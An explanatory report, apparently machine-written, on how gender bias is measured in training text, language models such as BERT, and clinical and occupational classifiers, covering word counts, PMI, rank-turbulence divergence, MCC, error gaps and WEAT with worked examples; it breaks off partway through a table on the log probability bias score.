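# Gender bias in training text and in language models: how each is measured and whether the measures agree

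## What is measured, and where: text, model and classifier

Gender bias in language technology is a systematic difference in how texts, or computer systems trained on texts, treat women and men. For example, writers put "nurse" near "she" more often than near "he". A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict words, can reproduce that association, and software built on the model may then make more mistakes about one gender than the other. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) write that researchers can look for bias in the training data, in the model's internal representations or in the applications built on the model, and they count choosing among these stages as one of the field's main difficulties. Scores taken at different stages do not necessarily match.

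### From general text to a decision about a patient

In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (2021), Minot, Cheney and colleagues built classifiers for ten common diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories. These read a patient's hospital notes and decided whether the patient had the condition. They were research tools that no hospital used, but the researchers built them by the standard method of the time, which has four stages.

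A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a large, general collection of text. Minot and colleagues used BERT, a Google model whose pretraining corpus held about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). BERT learned by masked prediction: the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words and word pieces), blanks out most of them, and adjusts the model until it gives the missing tokens a high probability. For example, if the corpus usually has "she" in the gap in "The nurse said ___ would be back at noon", training raises the probability of "she", even if nobody intends it to. The models behind today's chatbots instead learn to predict the next word from only the words before it, which lets them write running text. BERT and similar models are used to read and sort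 text, not to write it.

A model's embeddings partly show what it has learned. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a document, arranged so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed list. BERT's embeddings (768 numbers long in the basic version) are contextual, meaning they change with the sentence, so "discharge" from a hospital and "discharge" from a wound get different lists. This complicates measurement because researchers can't simply look up a contextual embedding and must choose an input to produce it.

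The task corpus is the text that a particular classifier is trained on and then applied to. Minot and colleagues mainly used MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients (26,121 recorded as male and 20,399 as female) with more than two million documents and a diagnosis code for each condition. They also used Clinical BERT, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further on notes from the same database.

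Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained model to the task. The builder adds a small layer to the model, feeds in notes with known diagnoses, and adjusts the numbers in the new layer, and usually some of those in the model itself, until the output matches the diagnoses. Jurafsky and Martin observe that small changes to the original model are generally enough. So most of what the model learned from Wikipedia and the books is still in it when it gives a yes or no for a new patient's notes.

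Many developers now skip fine-tuning. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the most common way to use a language model today is prompting, in which the user describes the task in ordinary words and the model writes the answer. The model has usually been through post-training, the later stages that turn a raw word predictor into an assistant. Post-training adds another set of texts and human judgements between the pretraining corpus and the decision.

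### Three points of measurement, two corpora

A corpus-level measure counts or ranks words in notes about women and in notes about men, without using a language model. A model-level measure examines a language model's embeddings, word probabilities or generated text before anyone builds it into a particular classifier. A classifier-level measure compares the finished classifier's errors or decisions for women with those for men.

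The literature uses other names for these, but they don't match exactly. Model-level measures are often called "intrinsic" and classifier-level ones "extrinsic"; *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses "upstream" for bias in the pretrained model and "downstream" for bias in the fine-tuned one. But Minot and colleagues call both word counts in the notes and distances between embeddings "intrinsic", although the counts involve no model. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) classifies a comparison of the probabilities a model gives to "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer" as "extrinsic", although no application is involved. Two papers that disagree about intrinsic bias may therefore have measured different kinds of things.

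The three kinds of measure also differ in how directly they bear on harm. Orgad and Belinkov imagine a program that filters job applications. If it selects a larger share of the qualified men than of the qualified women, qualified women lose interviews. If a model's embeddings merely place men's names nearer to "career" and women's names nearer to "family", it is unclear how this affects anyone. The effect of an imbalance in word counts is equally unclear. The case for measuring text or models therefore rests largely on the measurements being informative about bias in applications or helping someone to fix it.

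"The corpus" can mean either the pretraining corpus or the task corpus, which causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose a count in hospital notes shows that a word is hardly gendered, but in BERT's embeddings it sits close to the words for women. Each measure may be right about its own text, because BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, where people may well use the word differently. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the model distorted its text or that one of the measures is faulty.

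How far this worry applies depends on the study. Van der Wal and colleagues avoid the problem because they trained a small model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and computed their word statistics on those same words. The problem applies fully to Minot and colleagues, who compared word ranks from intensive-care notes with embeddings from general-purpose BERT. They did so deliberately, to bring out the discrepancy, and they advise anyone using the method in practice to make the comparison with whichever model the final system will contain. Many cases lie in between. For example, MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV supply over 95% of the clinical text used to train *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), a newer model for medical notes. If someone fine-tunes that model on MIMIC notes, their task corpus partly repeats text the model was already trained on.

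Even with the text held constant, the two scores may not be comparable because they may come from different metrics. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons of models with applications for using one metric for the model and another for the application. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the biases are unrelated, or only that the metrics are.

The distinction between a gender signal and an unwanted bias applies to text, models and classifiers. A gender signal is anything in a text that lets a reader or program predict the gender of the person described. Examples include "she" and "husband", but also "hysterectomy", which is medical information. The signal becomes an unwanted bias when a system's use of it changes outcomes for people in ways the task doesn't justify.

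### Two scores for a classifier

The obvious way to grade a classifier is accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. Accuracy misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Here are invented results for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have some condition:

| | Classifier answers "yes" | Classifier answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) |
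| Does not have it | 40 (false positives, FP) | 860 (true negatives, TN) |

The classifier is right 920 times, an accuracy of 92%. But a program that answered "no" for everybody would reach 90% and be useless. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) separates the two. It is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true answers and the predicted ones, and in terms of the four counts it reads

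MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For the table this gives (60 × 860 − 40 × 40) / √(100 × 100 × 900 × 900), or 50,000 / 90,000, which is about 0.56. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and tossing a coin scores 0 on average. The formula gives zero divided by zero for the program that always answers "no", but Chicco and Jurman (2020) show in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that 0 is the sensible value in that case.

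Minot and colleagues report their results in MCC. Besides classifiers for the ten diagnoses, they trained classifiers to predict the patient's gender from the notes, solely to measure the gender signal. On MIMIC-III, the gender classifiers scored above 0.9, while the diagnosis classifiers ranged from 0.23 for urinary tract infection to 0.67 for coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries). A patient's gender therefore seems far easier to recover from these notes than most of the patient's illnesses, though the comparison is rough because Minot and colleagues did not try to get the best possible diagnosis scores.

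A weakness of MCC is that it depends on how common a condition is. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends MCC over accuracy for unbalanced data but omits it from the list of scores with this dependence. *Mind your prevalence!* gives an example in which a model's MCC fell from 0.520 to 0.377 even though the model found 71% of the true cases instead of 68% and correctly ruled out 89% of the others instead of 85%. The only other change was that the share of true cases in the data rose from 60% to 90%. One should therefore be wary of comparing MCC values between a common diagnosis and a rare one, or between women and men when a disease is much more common in one group.

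A single MCC for all patients also says nothing about who bears the errors. For that one needs the error gap, the difference between women and men in a classifier's error rate. Here are the same 100 patients with the condition, split by gender:

| | Have the condition | Classifier finds | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Men | 60 | 42 | 70% |

The true positive rate is 45% for women and 70% for men, so the gap is −25 percentage points, and the MCC is still 0.56. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) made this version of the gap standard. It used 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. For each occupation, it subtracted the men's true positive rate, the share of men in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, from the women's. Researchers can compute a gap for false alarms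 the same way.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also proved that if a gender is in the minority in a group and the classifier finds its members at a lower rate, that gender's share of the people correctly found is smaller still. In the table, women are 40% of the patients who have the condition and 30% of those the classifier finds. A clinic that treated only the patients the classifier finds would treat a more male population than the one that is ill. The same risk was present in the biographies, where the gaps closely followed the existing imbalances. Across occupations, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was above 0.7 for every type of classifier in the study.

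The choice of test data affects some gaps much more than others. Orgad and Belinkov trained a classifier on the biographies and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation. The correlation between the true-positive gap and the share of women changed little, from 0.78 to 0.75. For the gap in precision (the share of people labelled "nurse" who are nurses), the correlation went from 0.71 to −0.80 on one balanced set and −0.89 on the other, so the same classifier appeared biased in the opposite direction. The true positive rate for women nurses is calculated only from women nurses, so the number of men in the test set should matter little. Precision also counts people from other occupations whom the classifier mislabelled as nurses, and balancing changes their numbers.

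### Women, men and who is missing

This report has so far treated gender as two categories, as does nearly all the research. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) reviews 176 papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds these systems. Gender was treated as two categories in 118 of the 126 papers collected in 2020 and in 41 of the 50 sampled a year later. About half the papers in each batch did not define gender and relied on stand-ins such as pronouns, first names and lists of paired words.

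Treating gender as binary leaves out nonbinary people altogether, and usually trans and intersex people as well. It also conflates things that can differ, including bodily sex, social gender and the grammatical gender of "he" and "she". The hospital dataset MIMIC-III, for example, records patients' sex, so "women" in a study of its notes means patients recorded as female. A trans man's notes may include both "he" and a hysterectomy, and a measure that places every word on a scale from female to male has no good way to handle that combination. Similarly, the gap in a classifier's error rates between two groups doesn't show how often it fails people in neither group.

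Many researchers acknowledge that treating gender as binary is a limitation. Minot and colleagues explain that their data allowed no alternative, and De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the binary model "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) still treats gender as strictly binary, though it calls this an oversimplification. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) finds that most work compares cisgender women and men, while research on everyone else appears separately under an LGBTQIA+ label. Exceptions include *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which scores language models on how they handle nonbinary identities, and *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), which had models infer the gender of imaginary schoolchildren from phrases and coded the answers as girl, boy or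 non-binary.

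## How bias in text is measured

The simplest way to measure bias across a corpus is to count gendered words. A researcher lists female and male words, counts both in the text and reports the ratio. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, used nine female English words, including "she", "hers", "woman" and "girls", and their nine male counterparts. In samples of 1,000 sentences, male words outnumbered female ones by 1.07 to 1 in web text and by more than 3 to 1 in news.

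A ratio like this measures how often women and men are mentioned, not the roles they appear in. Derner and colleagues call an imbalance in these counts representation bias and distinguish it from stereotyping. A text that mentions five male doctors and five female nurses has no representation bias but an obvious stereotype. If it instead mentions five male doctors and one female doctor, it has representation bias but no obvious stereotype.

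An overall count of gendered words and a measure based on mentions of occupations can show opposite biases in the same corpus. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, examined about 2.1 million instruction-response pairs used to post-train OLMo 3, an open family of language models. Female words were 7.7% more frequent than male ones, which alone would suggest that the corpus slightly favours women. But in mentions of 15 occupations, including engineer, chef and nurse, most of the occupations leaned male.

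Some datasets are built to have equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one called GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages for testing whether programs can match a pronoun to the right name. The survey notes that GAP's builders selected passages until the two kinds of pronoun were equally common, so counting pronouns in GAP does not measure their balance in Wikipedia.

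### The gendered company of an occupation

One way to measure stereotypes is to count the gendered words in passages that mention a given occupation and calculate the female share. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this for 220 occupations in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation. If "nurse" shares its sentences with 80 female words and 20 male ones, its female share is 80%.

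Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, count spans of three sentences. A span counts as female only if it contains a female word and no male word. A span that repeats "she" six times therefore counts once, and a span with both female and male words doesn't count. In pilot tests on Wikipedia, excluding the mixed spans made the count more precise and discarded few usable spans.

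Bommasani and Liang compared this crude method with human readers, who judged whether each passage about one of eight professions linked that profession to a woman or a man. The automatic scores correlated strongly with the human ones at every passage length, and most strongly at three sentences. The readers also agreed well with each other (0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Eight professions is a small test, but it suggests that many of the errors in single passages cancel out in the total.

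The stereotypical association score (STA) turns the shares for many occupations into one number. For each occupation it takes the total variation distance between the observed shares and a reference, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

distance = ½ (|female share − female reference| + |male share − male reference|).

With two genders the two differences are equal, so the distance is the gap between the female share and its reference. The STA is the average distance over all occupations. Against a 50/50 reference, the highest possible score is 0.5, and a corpus in which "nurse" is 80% female, "engineer" 20% and "librarian" 50% has distances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and an STA of 0.2. Bommasani and Liang leave out the ½, so their scores are twice as large for the same text.

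STA averages how far each occupation is from an even gender split, without recording the direction. A corpus in which every occupation is 70% male has an STA of 0.2, and so does one in which half the occupations are 70% male and half are 70% female. Women are underrepresented in the first corpus and segregated by occupation in the second, and these problems presumably need different fixes. Telling them apart requires the gender shares for each occupation.

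The choice of reference matters at least as much. Bommasani and Liang argue that bias is always relative to some standard, and that most measures leave theirs unstated. Suppose 80% of the gendered words around "nurse" are female, while 90% of nurses are women. The text then leans female by 30 percentage points relative to an even split, but male by 10 points relative to the workforce. Both references are valid for different questions, so a score is hard to interpret unless its reference is stated.

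Bommasani and Liang found that "librarian" leaned male in English Wikipedia, although librarians in the United States are stereotypically women. They attribute this to Wikipedia mostly discussing librarians who held high posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, and who were historically nearly all men. The count describes Wikipedia's text fairly, but it is a poor guide to the gender of librarians in general.

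### Pointwise mutual information

Raw shares have another weakness. If a corpus contains far more "he" than "she", nearly every occupation will look male, including those that are unusually female by the corpus's own standards. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, she) = log [P(w, she) / (P(w) × P(she))].

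Here P(w, she) is the probability that the word w and "she" occur together within a window of, say, ten words. Dividing it by P(she) gives P(w | she), the probability of finding w in the neighbourhood of "she". So the formula simplifies to log [P(w | she) / P(w)], and the same goes for "he". Subtract one from the other and P(w) cancels:

PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he) = log [P(w | she) / P(w | he)].

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, recommend this difference as a bias score because it has such a plain meaning. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the word is near "she" than near "he". Here are some invented counts for "nurse":

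| | "nurse" | All neighbouring words | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near "she" | 60 | 40,000 | 0.0015 |
| Near "he" | 40 | 100,000 | 0.0004 |

In this invented example, "nurse" is 3.75 times as likely to appear near "she" as near "he", and the natural logarithm of 3.75 is 1.32. Subtracting the two PMIs gives the same answer. If "nurse" makes up 0.0005 of all the words in the corpus, its PMI is log 3, or 1.10, with "she" and log 0.8, or −0.22, with "he", a difference of 1.32. The invented ratio is close to a real one. Using eight female and eight male words, Valentini and colleagues found that "nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near the female words as near the male words in a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia.

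PMI and the female share can disagree about which way a word leans. Suppose "teacher" occurs 40 times near "she" and 60 times near "he" in the same corpus, which has 40,000 female contexts and 100,000 male ones. The word's female share is 40%, so it leans male against a 50/50 reference. But its rate is 0.0010 near "she" and 0.0006 near "he", so it leans female by PMI. The measures disagree because PMI uses the corpus's own balance of female and male contexts as its reference. PMI is therefore good for finding which words are more gendered than the rest, but it does not detect a general shortage of women.

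This measure also lets us check whether a score might be due to chance. Valentini and colleagues show that, for a word that is rare among the neighbours of both pronouns, the 95% confidence interval is approximately the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the word's counts near "she" and "he". For "nurse", with counts of 60 and 40, the interval is 1.32 ± 0.40, which corresponds to a ratio between 2.5 and 5.6. In a text a twentieth of the size, the counts would be 3 and 2. The ratio would still be 3.75, but the interval would run from −0.47 to 3.11. Because that includes zero, the text would not be good evidence that "nurse" is more associated with either pronoun. The interval is probably too narrow, since it treats every co-occurrence as independent, and a single long article about one nurse can contain dozens.

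Valentini and colleagues found that an occupation word's PMI score in Wikipedia also correlates with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. The correlation across occupations was 0.69, and it rose to 0.79 when they gave more weight to the more precisely estimated scores.

Rare words are the main problem. If a word never occurs near "she", its probability there is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. Valentini and colleagues ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences. Synonyms cause a milder problem. PMI treats "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated words, so a researcher who wants both has to list both.

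### Rank-turbulence divergence

All the measures so far use neighbouring words to identify gender. When documents are already linked to a gender, as hospital notes are through the patient's record, one can instead split them into two groups by gender and compare their entire vocabularies. Rank-turbulence divergence (RTD), which Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence*, compares the words' ranks instead of their frequencies.

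The procedure is short. Count every word in each pile and rank the words from the most frequent (rank 1) downwards. Words with equal counts share the average of the ranks they would occupy. A word that occurs in only one pile goes into the other pile's ranking too, tied for last place with all the other missing words. This spares RTD the infinities of PMI. Each word then contributes

((α + 1)/α) × |1/r1^α − 1/r2^α|^(1/(α + 1)),

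where r1 and r2 are its ranks in the two piles and α is a setting that the researcher chooses. A word with the same rank in both contributes nothing.

Dodds and colleagues mostly illustrate the measure with α = 1/3. The factor in front is then 4, the outer exponent is 3/4, and the terms inside are the inverse cube roots of the ranks. For a word that ranks 8th in the notes about women and 1,000th in the notes about men, the inverse cube roots are 1/2 and 1/10. Their difference is 0.4, so the contribution is 4 × 0.4^(3/4), or about 2.01. For ranks 27 and 64, the difference is 1/3 − 1/4 and the contribution is about 0.62. For ranks 1,000 and 8,000, the difference is 1/10 − 1/20 and the contribution is about 0.42.

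The last two are worth comparing. The word that went from 1,000 to 8,000 moved 7,000 places, and its rank changed by a factor of eight. The word that went from 27 to 64 moved 37 places, by a factor of less than two and a half. Yet the second word contributes more, because it is much commoner. The setting α controls how strongly commonness counts, as the same three pairs show at other values:

| Ranks in the two piles | α → 0 | α = 1/6 | α = 1/3 | α → ∞ |
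|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 1,000 | 4.83 | 3.13 | 2.01 | 0.125 |
| 27 and 64 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 and 8,000 | 2.08 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.001 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. As α approaches 0, the contribution becomes |log(r1/r2)|, which depends only on the factor by which the rank changed, so the rarer word contributes far more than the word ranked 27 and 64. It still contributes more at α = 1/6, but by α = 1/3 it contributes less. As α grows without limit, the contribution becomes 1 divided by the better of the two ranks, and words like "the" and "and" dominate the list if their ranks differ at all.

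The low end of the scale is close to PMI. In most large texts, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the logarithm of the ratio of ranks is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of frequencies, with the opposite sign. This is the PMI difference with "a note about a woman" in place of "near she".

Dodds and colleagues used the measure to compare two days of Twitter, the day after the 2016 US presidential election and the second day of the far-right rally in Charlottesville in August 2017. "Charlottesville" rose from rank 67,220 to rank 113, while "Trump" fell only from 11 to 60. "Trump" still contributes the most at α = 1/3, about 1.17 by the formula above against 1.12 for "Charlottesville", but it isn't among the top 40 words at α = 1/6.

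The value of α partly determines which words come out as most distinctive, and there is no agreed way to choose it. Dodds and colleagues chose 1/3 after inspecting the resulting lists and finding a reasonable mix of common and rare words. A very low α gives more weight to rare words, whose ranks are unstable. About 60% of the distinct words on each of the two Twitter days did not occur on the other day, and most of those are typos, names and other accidents. Anyone who reports the "most gendered words" in a corpus by RTD should state which α they used and preferably show results for a second value.

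Adding up the contributions gives a total for the two piles. Dodds and colleagues divide this by the total the piles would have if they shared no words, so the result runs from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (no shared words). Minot and colleagues leave out this step, which doesn't change the order of the words. They chose RTD for their hospital notes because it worked well with different amounts of text about women and men. The words it ranked highly included "she", "husband" and "hysterectomy". *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) provides software for RTD in Matlab, JavaScript and Python.

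### What word counts need and what they miss

All of these measures require information about who is female and who is male. RTD takes it from document labels, which hospital records have but most internet text lacks. Each label also applies to the whole document, so when a woman's notes mention that her husband drove her to the hospital, "husband" and "he" both count as words about women, even though "husband" signals gender rather than describing her.

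The other measures need word lists, which someone has to choose. Bommasani and Liang found that their scores barely changed when they varied the lists, but they also cite earlier work in which other bias measures were very sensitive to the choice. Some text about people also contains none of the listed words. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 models write 9,600 stories about characters of a stated gender, and 15.9% were in the first person with no gendered pronouns, so a pronoun count would have missed them.

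To solve this, they had a second language model, Flan-T5, read each story and label the main character's gender. It agreed with the stated gender in 90.5% of cases, gave the opposite one in 5.5% and found none in 4.0%. They also used a language model to label the occupation mentions in the post-training corpus. The result is still a score for the text, but it is no longer a pure count. The labelling model can use context that a word list can't, but it may have its own gender stereotypes. If it tends to label nurses as women when the passage is unclear, the corpus will look more stereotyped than it is.

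Pure counts don't capture meaning or tone. "She is not a nurse" counts as a woman near "nurse", and so does "she asked the nurse for his name", although a rule that drops passages with both male and female words would exclude the second. "She was a brilliant engineer" and "she was a hopeless engineer" add the same amount to the female share of "engineer". Counting "brilliant" and "hopeless" separately would still not show whom they described.

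Counting single words also breaks up phrases. In the Twitter comparison, at the highest setting of α, the only word connected with Charlottesville among the top 40 was "white". It ranked there largely because people were writing "white supremacists", which the word alone doesn't reveal. One can rank two-word or three-word phrases in the same way, but each phrase is rarer than its parts, so the counts are smaller and the rankings noisier.

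Finally, a count can show that a difference exists but can't explain it. "Hysterectomy" is more frequent in notes about women because of anatomy, and "librarian" is associated more with men in Wikipedia because of who gets an article. If a word for complaining were more common in notes about women, the reason could be that women complained more, that their conditions hurt more, or that doctors described the same behaviour differently. Only the last is a bias of the writer, and a count can't distinguish it from the other two.

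### Languages with grammatical gender

Most of this work assumes the text is in English, where few words besides pronouns mark gender. Derner and colleagues cite an estimate that 38% of the world's population speaks a language with grammatical gender, in which every noun is masculine, feminine or sometimes neuter, whether or not it refers to a person.

Even basic English word lists don't carry over to other languages. To compare Wikipedia in nine languages, Chen, Mahoney and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias and Under-Representation in Natural Language Processing Across Human Languages*, started with ten English gendered word pairs from earlier research. They had to drop six, including "she" and "he". Farsi, Urdu and Wolof use the same word for both, and German "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you". "Her" and "his" fail in French, where the possessive agrees with the thing owned, so "sa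 mère" can mean "his mother" or "her mother". Occupation words are also difficult because only some have gendered forms. In Spanish, a writer is an "escritor" or an "escritora", but a journalist of either gender is a "periodista".

Derner and colleagues designed a method for Spanish and for Valencian, a closely related language. A large language model goes through the text sentence by sentence, finds every noun and pronoun, and labels whether each refers to a person and what its grammatical gender is. The researchers then divide the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones. Identifying which words refer to people matters most, because it excludes words like "el coche" (the car, masculine) and "la mesa" (the table, feminine). The method leaves out adjectives, which mostly copy the gender of a noun.

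They tested five models against 100 hand-labelled sentences in each language and chose GPT-4 Turbo. Its F-score, which combines the share of relevant words it found with the share of its answers that were right, was 90% for Spanish and 84% for Valencian. Samples from four Spanish collections had between 3.9 and 6.0 masculine references for every feminine one. Official and parliamentary documents in Valencian had between 2.0 and 2.9.

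The Spanish collections pair each sentence with its English translation, which helps show how much of the imbalance reflects an absence of women. In the web collection, the male-to-female ratio was nearly even on the English side, at 1.07 to 1, but more than 4 to 1 on the Spanish side. Paired sentences are supposed to mean the same thing, so both sides should describe the same men and women. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the English count uses only 18 words and ignores "teachers" and "presidents", while the Spanish count includes every noun for a person. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly for this reason.

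Another part comes from grammar. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so "los profesores" (the teachers) can refer to a group of women and one man. The method counts it as masculine. Derner and colleagues defend this because naming both ("profesores y profesoras") is now the preferred form, so they see the generic masculine as a way of leaving women out. That is a reasonable position about usage, but it means the ratio can't be read as the number of men mentioned for every woman. There can also be a smaller error in the opposite direction, because "la persona" (the person) is grammatically feminine and counts as female whatever the person's gender. Such words made up 5.8% of the Spanish data.

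The grammatical count may be more useful for predicting what a language model will learn, because the model trains on the words and has no other information about the gender of the people described. But it overstates the imbalance by an unknown amount when used to judge how fairly a newspaper covers women. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts*, have since used language models to count gendered references in text that other models wrote in those languages. Some models mentioned women and men about equally, while others mentioned men far more often.

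## How bias in a language model is measured

Researchers measure gender bias in a language model using its embeddings, its word probabilities or the text it writes, because the model, unlike its training text, contains no passages to count. Most early work used embeddings. Researchers now usually test commercial chat models by counting male and female characters in generated text, because developers rarely let outsiders see the models' internals.

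### Directions and distances between embeddings

One can picture an embedding as an arrow whose tip lies at the position given by its numbers. The standard measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

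The simplest bias score for a word is its cosine with "she" minus its cosine with "he". A similar score, projection, measures how far the word's embedding extends along the direction from "he" to "she", which is the embedding of "she" minus that of "he". Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "she" at (0.6, 0.8), "he" at (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" at (0.28, 0.96). The cosine of "nurse" is 0.936 with "she" and 0.800 with "he", a difference of 0.136. The direction from "he" to "she" is (−0.2, 0.2), which has a length of 0.283, and the projection is 0.136 / 0.283, or 0.48. If every embedding has length 1, as here, the two scores always rank words in the same order.

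A score based on a single pair of words is unreliable, since "she" and "he" may differ in more than gender, so most researchers use groups of female and male words. An influential method from 2016 applied principal component analysis to pairs of gendered words. This technique finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Most of the variation due to gender lay along one direction, as Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) recount in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. The alternative is to average the embeddings in each group and take the cosine between a word's embedding and each average.

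Bias scores based on averages seem to work better than those based on principal components. Bommasani and Liang scored 104 professions and compared the results with US employment figures. Their average-based scores correlated with the share of women in each profession, both in recent embeddings and in embeddings trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century, while scores based on principal components often did not. One earlier measure correlated negatively with the share of women, which they traced to its formula. The formula adds a word's cosine with "man" to its cosine with "woman" instead of subtracting one from the other, so a word like "scientist" scores highly if it is close to both.

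### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), published in 2017, compares whole groups of words. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts. A typical version takes a set X of female names, a set Y of male names, a set A of family words and a set B of career words. Each name w gets the score

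s(w) = average cosine with the words in A − average cosine with the words in B,

and the effect size is

(average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

Suppose two female names score 0.10 and 0.06 and two male names score −0.02 and −0.06. The averages are 0.08 and −0.04, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.063, so the effect size is 0.12 / 0.063, or 1.9, out of a maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.9. The effect size measures the difference between the averages relative to the spread of the scores, so a tiny difference can produce a large value.

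A separate permutation test measures statistical significance by reshuffling the names between the two groups and counting how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Four names can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so the p-value in this example can't fall below 1/6, however large the effect size.

Results can also depend on which words are available. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, ran WEAT on GloVe after removing names missing from BERT's vocabulary. They reproduced most of the original findings, but the link between African American names and unpleasant words was no longer significant. They attribute this to only five of those names remaining. Rare words are a problem even when they are in the vocabulary, because an embedding learned from only a few occurrences is unreliable.

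### Extracting one embedding from BERT

WEAT requires one embedding per word, but BERT produces a different one for each sentence the word appears in. Researchers commonly work around this by putting the word into a template such as "This is the ___", which they call "semantically bleached" because it is supposed to add no meaning. Some then use the embedding of a special token at the start of the input, which represents the whole sentence. Others use the word's own embedding, or average over several of the model's layers.

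Delobelle and colleagues tested whether these choices matter. They drew 20 random sets of professions and scored each set with BERT under 11 templates. If the bleached templates were neutral, a set that scored as especially biased under one should do so under the others. When they used the sentence token's embedding, the correlations between templates were often weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, produced scores that were not strongly correlated. Using the word's own embedding made the scores much more consistent across templates.

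Raw cosine values from BERT are also hard to interpret. Embeddings in such models tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine. If two random words typically have a cosine of 0.70, a cosine of 0.82 between "nurse" and "she" is weaker evidence of an association than it seems. If the cosine between "nurse" and "he" were 0.80, the gap would be only 0.02, and a different template might reverse it. A cosine from BERT therefore needs a baseline from the same model, the same layer and similar sentences, and is not comparable with a cosine from GloVe.

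Bommasani and Liang object to giving a contextual model a single bias score at all. They call this a "type error" because the bias in the model's embeddings depends on the text it is reading. BERT's embeddings of *New York Times* articles will differ from its embeddings of posts on a misogynistic forum. They propose choosing a corpus and averaging each word's embeddings over all its appearances there. Another method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from an embedding whether human readers would link that use of the word to a woman or a man. Both methods measure a model's bias on a particular corpus.

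### The log probability bias score

Another way around the problem is to use the model's predictions instead of its embeddings. BERT fills the gap in "___ is a doctor" with "he" 62% of the time and "she" 32% of the time, according to Delobelle and colleagues. This difference could be due to the word "doctor", or only because BERT predicts "he" more often in general.

The log probability bias score, which Kurita and colleagues introduced, separates these two explanations. It compares the pronoun's probability with its probability when the occupation is hidden too:

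score(she) = log [P(she in "___ is a nurse") / P(she in "___ is a ___")].

The same calculation gives a score for "he", and the bias score is the difference between them. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | P(she) | P(he) |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is a nurse" | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| "___ is a doctor" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "___ is a ___" | 0.20 | 0.60 |

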